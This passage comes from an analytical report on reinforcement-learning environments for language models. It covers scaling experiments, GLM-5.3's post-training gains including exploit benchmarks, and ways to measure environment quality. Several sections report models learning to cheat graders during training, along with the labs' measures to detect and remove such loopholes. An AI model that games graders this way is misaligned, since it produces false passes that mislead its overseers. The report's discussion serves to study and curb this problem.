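The comparison doesn't establish that the smallest collection has the best environments, because that collection's makers ran it and the three teams used different training methods. Much of the gain came from imitation, since the EnvFactory models learned from 1,622 example conversations before RL. RL alone raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on requests that take several turns from 33.5% to 41.4%, compared with 48.5% when the model learned from the examples first. On τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark, RL alone lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by about three points.

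Results on that benchmark also vary between laboratories. Xu, Wang and colleagues found that AWM's 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.9 points below the untrained model, while Dong and colleagues found that it scored 8.2 points above. Researchers are far from measuring a collection's quality precisely if they can't agree on whether it helps or harms a model.

### Different kinds of practice

Other things are easier to keep equal when environments are simple. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of 20,000 computer-generated coding problems. The first set came from a single environment, in which the model had to write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. The second had 5,000 problems from that environment and 5,000 from each of three others. The tasks in those three were to predict a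 program's output, to work out which input had produced a given output, and to find an input that makes a program fail a test.

Qwen3-8B did better on mathematics after training on four environments than after training on one, though neither set included mathematics. On new coding problems, the model trained on one environment was slightly more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but the model trained on four was more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. Training on one environment also made the model better at easy problems but worse at medium-difficulty ones, which training on four avoided.

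The four environments also compared well with problems written by people. Both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B did better on mathematics after training on the 20,000 synthetic problems than after training on 25,000 real ones from coding contests, and they were again more likely to solve a coding problem within ten attempts. Sancaktar and colleagues also tried 81,000 real problems, but the increase did little for Qwen3-8B, whose scores levelled off early with either number.

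Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern with their puzzle environments. They trained four models on collections of environments of different sizes, then tested them on 50 environments held out of training. All four models did better when trained on more environments. The supply of puzzles is unlimited, so a shortage of them can't explain the difference.

The advantage of variety can be very small. *Forge* (2026) reports that a model trained on ten kinds of optimization problem averaged 53.6 on tests outside that field, compared with 53.0 for a model trained on three. The model trained on ten kinds had less than a third as much data for each, so variety made up for the smaller amount. But a difference of 0.6 points is weak support for the paper's claim that variety drives generalization.

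### Better environments at the same number

Most of these experiments change the number or variety of environments. A few keep the number fixed and change something else.

Sancaktar and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training Qwen3-8B separately on three sets of 3,036 problems, one easy, one medium and one hard. Training on easy problems gave the fastest early progress, but training on medium ones gave equal or better results overall and better results on the harder tests. Hard problems slowed learning, as the theory of difficulty predicts. Problem sets of the same size can therefore have quite different effects.

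Two other papers change environments to suit the model. In *EnvHarness* (2026), environments aimed at the limits of a model's ability give better results on SWE-bench Verified than the same number of ordinary ones. Software extracts written advice from the environments for the model to consult during the test, but the model's parameters don't change. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) makes existing environments much harder, lowering Claude Opus 5's success rate on one benchmark from 87% to 29%. In all nine comparisons, models trained to imitate attempts in the harder versions did better than models trained to imitate attempts in the originals. Neither paper therefore shows what RL on better environments would do.

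He et al. come closest to measuring environment quality. They mix real and generated environments, then use the fitted law to calculate how many real ones would have given the same result. With equal numbers of each, an environment generated with AWM's software is worth 0.71 of a real one, and one from a rival method, GenEnv, is worth 0.66. Quality also limits how much generated material a laboratory can use. With about nine generated environments for every real one, success was 5% lower than with real ones alone.

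This score would suit the role of a measure because it has a clear unit and can be used to compare suppliers. But it requires a reliable law and, like any direct test of quality, it requires training models first. He and colleagues add that it depends on the model, the generator, the grader and how the developer filters the results. AWM scored 0.71 in their experiments, yet the released AWM model fell below its starting point in the EnvFactory comparison.

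### Environments as a cause and as a predictor

These experiments support the claim that more varied environments improve small models, in some cases even when the total amount of practice stays the same. This claim is weaker than the second premise, that recent gains come from environments, because the experiments can't show how much of the progress at the frontier came from them. The largest model in the study by He and colleagues has 32 billion parameters, and the teams that trained on large collections of tool environments used models of 14 billion or fewer. A much larger model may already have learned from pretraining what a small one learns from its first hundred environments.

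The tests also often resemble the training. He et al. tested website agents on new tasks, but on the same five sites used in training. Their software tests use repositories absent from training, although the task is still to repair code. Gains in mathematics from training in coding environments are better evidence of a general effect, but mathematics and code are related, and both have exact answers.

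The fourth premise, that environment quality predicts capability better than the alternatives, has less support. The number of environments predicts results fairly well within one experiment, where every environment comes from the same generator, but not across collections, as the three rival sets show. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. If that is right, a law fitted to one collection may not apply to another.

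Measures of variety have a similar weakness. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) points out that developers usually judge variety by comparing task descriptions, tools or subject areas, but these differences may not reflect the range of abilities a model learns. For example, a hundred simulated shops and a hundred simulated banks may cover two subject areas but teach only one skill, filling in forms.

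Some observable features of environments may still help predict results. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) examined which environments best preserve a model's ability in other fields. The best ones gave the model a lot of information at each step and required long chains of planning. They did not need to be realistic. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over well even to simulated science experiments. To support the fourth premise, scores based on such features would have to predict results better than model size does.

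## GLM-5.3: more training on environments at the same model size

The experiments on adding environments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show whether more training in environments still helps a model near the frontier. The best public evidence on this comes from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) described the release as a bet that intensive post-training could improve coding and cybersecurity without a larger underlying model. The two GLM models share a base model, and all the improvements came from post-training, according to Z.ai's documentation page, *GLM-5.3*.

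The table gives some of the results from Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*.

| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Complete jobs at a command line | 4.6 | 28.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench | Office work in simulated apps | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| ExploitBench | Exploit real software flaws | 24.4 | 54.4 |
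| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer very hard questions | 54.7 | 62.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks at a command line | 23.8 | 28.5 |

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 53 and GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the index from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests.

Z.ai ran most of the tests on its card itself, and it didn't always test both models the same way. The card shows a rise from 81.0 to 88.2 on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1. But SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* notes that GLM-5.2 scored 82.7 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, which Z.ai also used for GLM-5.3. With both models in Claude Code, the gain is 5.5 points instead of 7.2. That 1.7-point difference matters on an easy test but is too small to explain a rise from 4.6 to 28.3.

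### How many parameters the two models have

Published sizes for both models range from 744 to 753 billion parameters. Z.ai's code repository, *GLM-5* (2026), lists GLM-5.2 at 744 billion, with 40 billion active. SemiAnalysis counted 753,329,940,480 parameters in the model's files.

The two parameter counts apparently differ because only the higher one includes an extra layer that drafts several tokens ahead to speed up the model's output. According to the published configuration, the model has 78 layers apart from this one, and 75 of them each contain 257 experts of about 38 million parameters. With attention, the embeddings and the remaining layers, the total is about 743 billion, close to Z.ai's own figure. The drafting layer adds about 10 billion. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same total by either count.

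### The new environments

Z.ai wanted tasks closer to real expert work than to coding exercises, and some of the new ones would take an experienced engineer several days. In one, the model gets the working environment of an engineer who maintains the systems for training AI, including computing clusters, internal documents, code and the results of past experiments. It has to find what is slowing training, fix it, run experiments and deliver a measurable speedup without introducing errors.

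Building such tasks by hand is slow, so Z.ai gave much of the work to AI agents. Research agents collect patterns from real jobs and turn them into environments with many dependent steps and facts that the model can't see at the start. A judge agent then attempts each task to confirm that it is solvable. The pipeline writes the grader without access to the reference solution. Z.ai then studies models' attempts so that it can find and remove ways to score without doing the work.

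Baseten, a company that hosts the model, explains in *GLM 5.3* that every grader has to get three known cases right. The grader must pass a correct solution, fail an attempt in which the agent did nothing, and fail one that left the task unfinished.

These precautions target impossible tasks and false passes, which did the most harm in the experiments with small models. But a grader can get all three cases right and still accept a wrong answer that is close to the right one. This kind of error stopped learning in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Z.ai then depends on finding the loophole before the model in training does. In its documentation, Z.ai gives no error rates for the graders and no count of the environments, and it concedes that people still do a meaningful amount of the work.

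### Jie Tang's "controlled experiment"

Five days after the release, Z.ai's founder Jie Tang posted an essay on X called "Thoughts About Scaling Law". He was answering critics who had asked why the company hadn't trained a new base model, according to 张's article *智谱创始人唐杰聊Scaling Law* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Tang retells the history from Kaplan's scaling laws to Chinchilla and mixtures of experts, and calls the race to a trillion parameters a detour that the whole field took before turning back.

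Tang argues that a model's total parameters determine how many facts it can store, while its active parameters and the depth of each pass through the network determine how well it sustains a long chain of reasoning. He cites Roberts and colleagues' finding that knowledge benefits more from parameters and reasoning more from data. Finding a software vulnerability can take 20 linked inferences, and he argues that once a model is large enough to hold the necessary knowledge, more total parameters don't help it link them.

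He then presents GLM-5.3 as a controlled experiment. The base model, the architecture and both parameter counts stayed the same, and the only difference was another month of RL training on long tasks in a larger set of environments.

Z.ai changed several things at once that month. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Z.ai's launch post as crediting "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute spent training on them". Any of the three could have produced much of the gain. Z.ai also made its RL system more than 2.3 times as fast, so the same hardware could do more than twice as much training in a month. The company has not published how much compute it used, so the only measure of the amount of training is its duration of one month.

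Another possible cause, improved multi-teacher distillation, has little to do with environments. Baseten lists it among the changes for GLM-5.3. In this method, the model writes an answer and a stronger specialist model, such as one for code or mathematics, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. Unlike a pass-or-fail grader, a teacher provides information on every token. If Z.ai relied on this method heavily, some of the improvement came from the teacher models.

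To isolate the effect of the environments, Z.ai would have to train another copy of the base model with the same methods and compute, but only on the environments it used for GLM-5.2. To separate the effect of better environments from that of more environments, it would also need a copy trained on the same number of new environments as there were old ones. The results of He and colleagues suggest that the old set would have given diminishing returns, but those results come from much smaller models.

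The comparison isolates the effect of post-training as a whole better than most public comparisons of large models do. By contrast, post-training can't explain all of GLM-5.2's gain over GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher on the index at the same size, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), but Z.ai had also changed the model's attention and trained it to handle five times as much text at once.

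However, the result may not carry over to every base model. *GLM-5* (2026), the model family's technical report, describes a phase between pretraining and post-training that trained the model on long records of agents at work, so GLM-5.3's base had already been trained on a good deal of agent behavior before RL began.

Tang says he chose post-training because it had the most room for improvement at the time. He adds that the other options, a larger base model, more pretraining data and more computation per token, have not reached their limits. The newsletter Latent Space made a much stronger claim in its headline, *Death of Params*, than Tang makes in the essay.

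### Which abilities improved

Artificial Analysis has tested GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 on a later version of its index. The scores below come from its *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)* and *Kimi K3 (max) vs. GLM-5.2 (max)*. Scores for the first two tests after the index are ratings based on comparisons between models. AA-Omniscience scores range from −100 to 100, and scores for the other tests are percentages.

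| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 753 billion | 753 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Index, version 4.3 | 34 | 45 | 44 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 1231 | 1515 | 1492 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks) | 1406 | 1676 | 1565 |
| AutomationBench-AA (work in business apps) | 28 | 62 | 58 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line jobs) | 1 | 42 | 13 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51 | 59 | 59 |
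| Humanity's Last Exam | 41 | 42 | 47 |
| GDP.pdf (professional documents) | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| CritPt (physics research problems) | 21 | 19 | 23 |
| AA-Omniscience (reliable knowledge) | 4 | 14 | 20 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts) | 78 | 80 | 89 |

The independent results confirm that GLM-5.3 is much better than GLM-5.2 at working as an agent, but the improvement was narrow. In a simple average of the ten tests, with ratings converted to Artificial Analysis' percentage scale, the four agent tests account for over four fifths of the rise. Scores for difficult questions, professional documents and physics hardly changed.

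On Humanity's Last Exam, Z.ai's card lists a gain of nearly eight points when the models can use tools. Artificial Analysis found a gain of one point, apparently without tools, since its score for GLM-5.2 matches the one Z.ai had published for that model without them. Post-training seems to have made the model better at looking things up and calculating, without adding much to its knowledge. The ten-point rise on AA-Omniscience is consistent with this, because that test penalizes wrong answers but not refusals, so a model can gain points by declining to answer questions it would have gotten wrong.

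This pattern fits Ord's hypothesis that RL improves models mainly on what they practise. It would also fit Z.ai having trained for the tests. Lambert observes that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and that Z.ai's position on public indexes directly affects its share price. He still considers the scores genuine, but expects GLM-5.3 to be narrower than its American rivals.

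Z.ai's private coding test is inconclusive. Its tasks are secret, but Z.ai designed both the test and the training environments, and may have had the same idea of realistic work in mind for both. FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects run by the company Proximal, is better evidence. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on it and GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. But FrontierSWE is also a coding test, so it can't show whether the skills carry over to unrelated work.

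The measured gain also depends on the version of the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.3 led GLM-5.2 by seven points on the version in use when GLM-5.3 launched and by 11 on version 4.3. The models were the same in both comparisons, but the tests were different.

### Comparisons with larger models

Kimi K3 has 3.7 times as many total parameters as GLM-5.3 and 2.6 times as many active ones, but the two are practically tied on the index. On GDPval-AA v2, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, Z.ai's card lists Artificial Analysis' launch ratings as 1769 for GLM-5.3 and 1682 for Kimi K3. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 87-point lead means GLM-5.3 would win about 62% of direct comparisons. GLM-5.2 was rated 1508, well below Kimi K3, so the additional post-training was enough to move GLM ahead.

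Kimi K3 is still ahead on knowledge, physics and long texts. It also leads on newer and harder tests in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) vs. Kimi K3 (Max)*, scoring 26.9% on HLE-Diamond against 17.9% for GLM-5.3, and 40.5% against 33.5% on a harder set of physics problems. This agrees with Li's finding that a model's size predicts how many facts it can recall. But Moonshot also used different pretraining data and a different design, and K3 can process images, which may help it with professional documents, while GLM-5.3 can't.

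The smaller model isn't necessarily cheaper to use. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, less than a third of the $15 Moonshot charges for Kimi K3. Yet an average task on version 4.3 of the index cost $2.01 with GLM-5.3 and $2.00 with Kimi K3, partly because GLM-5.3 used about 50% more tokens. GLM-5.2 scored lower on the index but cost $0.96 per task, less than half as much as GLM-5.3. On Z.ai's coding test, however, GLM-5.3 used fewer output tokens than GLM-5.2, about 75,000 per task at its highest setting compared with 96,000.

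GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks on that coding test, up from 23.4% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 39.5% and needed only about 57,000 tokens per task. The gap is wider on ExploitBench, where Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. These results are weak evidence about the effect of size because Anthropic hasn't published its models' parameter counts. Latent Space repeats estimates of three to seven trillion for Fable, but Anthropic also invests heavily in environments, so size may not be the only reason for its models' higher scores.

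Comparing two of Z.ai's models is a little more informative. GLM-5.3-Flash, released in the same month, has 320 billion parameters. It scores 28 on version 5 of the index, compared with 32 for the full model, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* and *GLM-5.3*, respectively. Size probably contributes to that four-point lead, but the two models may also have been trained differently.

The companies treat size and environments as complementary. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, describes RL in both real and synthetic environments, so the company was not relying on size alone. Lambert sees pretraining as Moonshot's particular strength and post-training as Z.ai's. Yet Z.ai more than doubled the size of its models in February 2026, from 355 to 744 billion parameters. It called scaling "still one of the most important ways" to improve a model in its introduction to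 that generation, which FriendliAI's *GLM 5* reproduces. Z.ai thus made GLM-5.3 by first enlarging the base model and then spending six months improving it. ByteDance may be about to enlarge its models too. The week before GLM-5.3 came out, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that the company was discussing a model with more than five trillion parameters.

### Cyber capability

Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber capability "emergent", though part of it was deliberate. The company added data and environments for discovering vulnerabilities and expected the model to get better at finding them. It didn't expect the ability to grow so fast as training continued, or the model to begin planning complete attacks that require exploiting several weaknesses in sequence.

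The score on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find and trigger flaws in source code, rose from 77.2% to 84.5%, slightly above Mythos 5's. The ExploitBench score more than doubled. GLM-5.3 completed 105 of the 869 exploitation tasks in ExploitGym within two hours, compared with 29 for GLM-5.2 and 181 for Mythos 5.

Z.ai concludes that the gains were largest in the later stages of an attack, where its models are also furthest behind. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that already scores 77% can't double its score. GLM-5.3 eliminated 32% of GLM-5.2's shortfall on CyberGym and 40% on ExploitBench, so the gains differ much less than they appear to from the raw scores. The ExploitGym result also depends on speed, because Z.ai calculated the time limits as if GLM-5.3 produced 115 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis has measured between 68 and 93, and a slower model would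 finish fewer tasks in two hours.

Outside benchmarks, Z.ai and Chinese security teams have also used the models to find 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Experts rated 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium or high severity, and the oldest had been in the code for about 40 years. This work began with GLM-5.2, so the total doesn't show how much the new training added.

Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test the model first. But GLM-5.2 had been free to download since June, and anyone with suitable environments and enough compute could have tried similar training on it. A regulator who watched only for new pretraining runs would not have noticed such training.

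## Whether outsiders can measure environment quality

Z.ai hasn't published how many environments it used for GLM-5.3 or how good they were, so outsiders need a proxy for quality. They could count a laboratory's environments, add up what it spent on them, or train a standard model on them and measure how much it improves. A useful proxy has to be observable, comparable between models, predictive of capability and hard to inflate.

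### Counting environments

Some Chinese developers publish counts. The table draws on three technical reports, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), and on a post by MiniMax.

| Model | Published count | What the developer counted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85,267 | Tasks of four kinds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,827 | Environments, for one of the four kinds only |
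| MiniMax-M2.1 | Over 100,000 | Environments, each with one software issue, its code and its tests |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Over 100,000 | Coding tasks |
| MiMo-V2.6 | "Thousands" | Simulated workplaces for professional tasks |

MiniMax's count of 100,000 environments is about 55 times DeepSeek's 1,827, but DeepSeek's figure covers only its general tasks, such as planning a trip. DeepSeek also used 24,667 coding tasks, 50,275 search tasks and 5,908 tasks in a code notebook. If each coding task counts as an environment, as it does at MiniMax, and web search and the notebook count as one each, DeepSeek had 26,496 environments and MiniMax had about four times as many. If all the coding tasks share one environment, DeepSeek had 1,830.

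Papers also report different sizes for the same collection. *EnvSched* (2026) lists 953 tasks for EnvFactory, about 7,000 for EnvScaler and 1,000 environments for AWM. The EnvFactory team's comparison gave 2,575 tasks, 11,572 tasks and 526 environments, respectively. Some of these figures may cover everything a team built, and others only what it used for training.

Counts are easy to inflate. MiniMax describes making more tasks from existing code histories by adding bugs, merging neighboring changes, or asking the model to write tests instead of a fix. These variants may be useful, but they don't add new repositories, and He and colleagues found that adding new worlds helps more than adding versions of existing ones.

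Better quality control can also lower the number of environments or tasks a lab reports. DeepSeek generated thousands of general environments and kept only those with tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. Xiaomi's final training run for MiMo-V2.6 had 30 steps with 1,568 tasks each, so the model learned from at most 47,040 different tasks in that run. That is less than half the number of coding tasks Xiaomi reported for MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026, even though the MiMo-V2.6 report is about scaling up RL.

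### Quality checks inside laboratories

Laboratories assess environment quality themselves. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes rating each task for difficulty and correctness. A task is correct if its problem, environment and grader have no critical flaws. Several agents attempt a new task, and another agent inspects their attempts for factual errors, mismatches between the instruction and the grading, and ways to cheat.

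Xiaomi goes further and publishes a result. Before training, it had an agent search the environments for ways to cheat, fixed what the agent found, and repeated this until it found nothing more. During the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. Unlike an error rate measured before training, this figure reflects what the model learned to exploit. But it includes only the cheating that Xiaomi's own software confirmed, so a laboratory with a weaker detector would report a lower number.

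### Prices and spending

Prices at least share a common unit. Most of the people Barber and Denain interviewed about prices put a task at $200 to $2,000. A few complex software tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. *The data industry is still immature*, a blog post, cites reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pay over $1 million for some individual environments.

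These prices depend on much besides quality. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights alone make an environment four to five times as expensive. Software used by He and colleagues generated environments for $4.10 each, about a five-thousandth of the price of a simple website copy, though the difference in how much they teach a model is probably smaller.

Total spending is harder to observe than prices. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending was only a plan, equal to about 5% of OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2026. Newer figures cover more than environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies. Forbes attributed the figure to two entrepreneurs, who said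 they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, and gave no separate amount for environments. Lawfare puts the same spending at over $500 million and says American data companies sell billions of dollars' worth of customized training data every year.

Mercor, which sells environments and other training data, doubled its annualized revenue from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, according to the interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. The figure covers the whole company, and the interview took place at an event where Mercor's chief executive was making the case for environments.

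Purchases also leave out the environments that laboratories build themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Building in-house saves laboratories the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. Even purchases are hard to add up because individual teams and researchers often sign their own contracts with data companies, according to The Information. A laboratory could therefore improve its environments while its visible spending on them fell.

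### The dispute over what a task is worth

Prices would say more about quality if laboratories had a strong reason to pay for better tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that they do. Their essay, published by Mechanize in August 2025, starts from the $15 per million output tokens that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. Compute used for training could have been sold to users at that price, so they treat it as the cost. They put an average attempt at a frontier task at about 100,000 tokens and expected 500,000 a year later. With 64 attempts per task, one training run would cost

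500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480 per task

Laboratories reuse each task in several research and production runs. If they use a task five times, the compute costs $2,400. Erdil and colleagues conclude that spending that much on compute for a $100 task would make little sense, and that laboratories would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The argument shows why better tasks become more valuable as compute per task rises, but not how much a laboratory should pay for them. Suppose it can buy as many ordinary tasks as it wants, all equally useful, for $200 each, or a better one for $1,000. With $2,400 of compute per task, the totals are $2,600 and $3,400, so the better task is worth buying if the model learns at least 31% more from it. With $240 of compute, the totals are $440 and $1,240, and the model has to learn almost three times as much. The case for expensive tasks therefore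 depends heavily on the compute estimate.

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that a hard software task would use $10 to $1,000 of compute, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. In the comments, he agreed with the direction of the Mechanize essay but thought it overstated spending on the average environment by perhaps ten times or more, because many training tasks are smaller than the essay assumes and the price users pay can easily be three times what the compute costs the company. He also expected spending on environments to be about a tenth of spending on RL compute, because a laboratory can quickly buy more compute from an established industry but can't scale up environment building as fast. He found it more plausible that laboratories would pay Mechanize's prices for some high-quality environments than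 for typical ones.

Xiaomi has since published enough to check Mechanize's compute estimate. It spent $2.6 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with about a trillion parameters, and made 16 attempts at each task. The run used tasks 47,040 times, so each use cost about $55, compared with Mechanize's estimate of $480. Using a task five times would cost about $276.

Greenblatt's total looks closer to Xiaomi's cost than Mechanize's does, though not for all of his reasons. Xiaomi spent less than Mechanize's essay estimated, mainly because it made a quarter as many attempts and each one averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens instead of 500,000. Including grading and updating the model, Xiaomi's tokens cost $23 to $32 per million, more than the essay's $15. Each attempt cost $3.45, which is more than Greenblatt assumed but less than Mechanize's $7.50. This is one company's run, and the leading American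 laboratories may use longer tasks and more attempts.

Barber and Denain's range of $200 to $2,000, published five months after the essay, was still below a few thousand dollars. Mechanize has a direct interest, since it sells the labor-intensive tasks that its essay recommends. If laboratories followed its advice, they would raise the price of a task in proportion to the compute they use on it. Prices would then add little information beyond what training compute already provides.

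### Testing environments on a reference model

A more direct approach is to hold the model fixed and change only the environments, as DataComp-LM did with text. A public test could work as follows:

1. The testers choose an open model and publish the exact version, the RL method and the compute budget.
2. They train at least three copies of it on each set of environments, since results vary between runs.
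3. They train other copies on an ordinary set, as a control.
4. They test every copy on secret tasks from kinds of work that none of the sets cover.
5. They publish each set's average gain over the control.

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Training tasks | Score on the set's own kind of work | Score on unseen work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 40% | 30% |
| Control set | 1,000 | not tested | 32% |
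| Set A | 1,000 | 62% | 36% |
| Set B | 5,000 | 70% | 33% |

Set B has more tasks and produces the higher score on its own kind of work, but its quality score is only one point, while Set A's is four. The test needs unseen work because training on one kind of work can make a model worse at other kinds. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* reports preliminary experiments in which scores on unseen environments fell while scores on the training environments rose, so some sets could have negative quality scores.

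Small differences would be hard to establish. With 500 test tasks, the standard error of the three-point gap between A and B is about three points if the two scores are independent. Reducing it to one point would take about 4,500 tasks, although comparing the two models task by task would lower that number.

Parts of this test already exist. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on five environments that included a shopping site, a simulated household and a crafting game. Xiaomi trained separate copies of one 9-billion-parameter model on coding, cybersecurity, office and visual tasks, and scores rose on all 11 tests it lists. The average gain was 10.2 points on the four internal tests, whose tasks come from the same distributions as the training tasks, and 5.9 points on the seven public benchmarks. Since Xiaomi tested each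 copy only on its own field, the results don't show which set of training tasks was best for unseen work.

Xiaomi's results show how much a model's starting point matters. Before RL, Xiaomi trained the model to imitate attempts by the company's larger models, which raised its AutomationBench score from 5.0% to 30.3%. RL then added 2.8 points. Without that preparation, the same environments might have produced a much larger gain, or none.

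Sellers have begun to advertise results of this kind. According to EconoTimes, Mercor reported that training on 1,928 tasks raised the score of Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, from 16.1% to 27.3% on a separate set of 480 tasks. This 11-point gain can't be compared with Xiaomi's because the model, the training and the test all differ.

### Cost, choice of model and secrecy

A reference test of this kind is expensive. Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on RL for MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a 310-billion-parameter model, or about $19 each time it used a task. At that rate, training three copies for five passes through 1,000 tasks would cost about $290,000. The tasks themselves would cost $200,000 to $2 million at Barber and Denain's prices.

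A small reference model is cheaper, but it may fail every attempt at tasks that suit a frontier model. The test would then score the environments that leading laboratories most want as worthless. Testers would also have to replace the reference model as models improve, and scores from before and after each replacement would not be directly comparable.

Leakage would be a problem even if the test tasks stayed secret, because a supplier could submit one version after another, learn from the scores what kind of work scores well, and build environments for it. The testers would have to limit submissions and keep writing new tasks.

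Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Customers pay extra for exclusive environments so that competitors can't use them, and laboratories want to hide what they are training for. A trusted tester could run the environments on sealed computers and publish only the scores. But suppliers would still choose which environments to submit, and a laboratory gains little by submitting its own.

### Open libraries

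Open libraries solve much of the engineering problem. *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) explains how OpenEnv gives environments a common interface. Whether the task is a word puzzle or a calendar, the training software starts an attempt, sends an action and receives an observation and a score. Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a public hub of environments built with its own library, Verifiers. LMSYS (2026) describes Miles, an open training system that connects to OpenEnv, Verifiers and three other libraries. A tester can therefore train one model on environments from many builders without rewriting each environment. Xiaomi has released its 9-billion-parameter model, about 7,000 of its tasks and its training software, so testers also have a candidate for the reference model.

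A common interface doesn't make the scores comparable, because each environment's author still decides how to grade. Results can also depend heavily on how tasks are worded. In Calendar Gym, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the tasks gave a calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when the same tasks described the calendar in ordinary words. Technical failures can also look like poor work by the model. One OpenEnv maintainer found that a project on painting with code gave a score of zero when the grading software timed out, as if the model had painted badly. Outside testers would have to exclude such attempts and use the same version of each environment throughout.

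The hub also contains environments based on well-known benchmarks, according to Barber and Denain, so those benchmarks couldn't serve as unseen work.

The table applies the four tests to each stand-in.

| Stand-in | Can outsiders observe it? | Is it comparable? | Does it predict capability? | Is it hard to inflate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of environments | For some developers | No common unit | Only within one collection | No |
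| Spending | Mostly from leaks and estimates | Yes, in dollars, but it omits in-house work | Weakly at best | No |
| Share of cheating in training | Rarely | No, detectors differ | Unknown | No |
| Gain on a reference model | For released environments | Yes, with the same model and budget | Unknown for much larger models | Yes, if the test tasks stay secret and change often |

Outsiders could now rank open collections of environments by how much they improve a particular small model. They can't rank the environments that OpenAI, Anthropic or Z.ai train on, and the claim about AI progress depends on those. The third premise holds inside laboratories, which can train on their own environments and measure the result, but not yet for the public.

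## What environments imply for forecasts

Forecasters can't measure the environments inside the leading laboratories either, but they still have to decide whether better environments should make them expect faster progress. Greenblatt argued against this, though it may seem obvious if environments have become a main cause of progress. The argument appeared in the same 2025 essay that estimated what a training task costs in compute.

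### Improvements already in the trend

The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies acquired better environments in late 2024 and 2025, and these produced a substantial part of the progress in that period.
2. Long-running trends in AI are the sum of many advances, each of which feels like a huge deal to the people working on it. Without new ones, progress would slow.
3. Companies will put more effort into environments, but that effort will come out of other work that was nearly as valuable.
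4. Better environments will therefore help keep progress on its trend without pushing it above the trend.

Suppose a capability index rises ten points a year, and better environments account for four of them. If environments keep improving at the same pace, the index will rise by ten points again next year. A forecaster who extended the trend and then added four points for environments would count their contribution twice. For the index to rise by 14 points, environments would have to improve twice as fast without slowing progress elsewhere. If they stopped improving, the rise would fall to six points.

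The first step is Greenblatt's expectation rather than a measured result. The argument also applies only to forecasts that extend a trend in results. Someone who forecasts capability from training compute alone leaves out environments and may need to add them.

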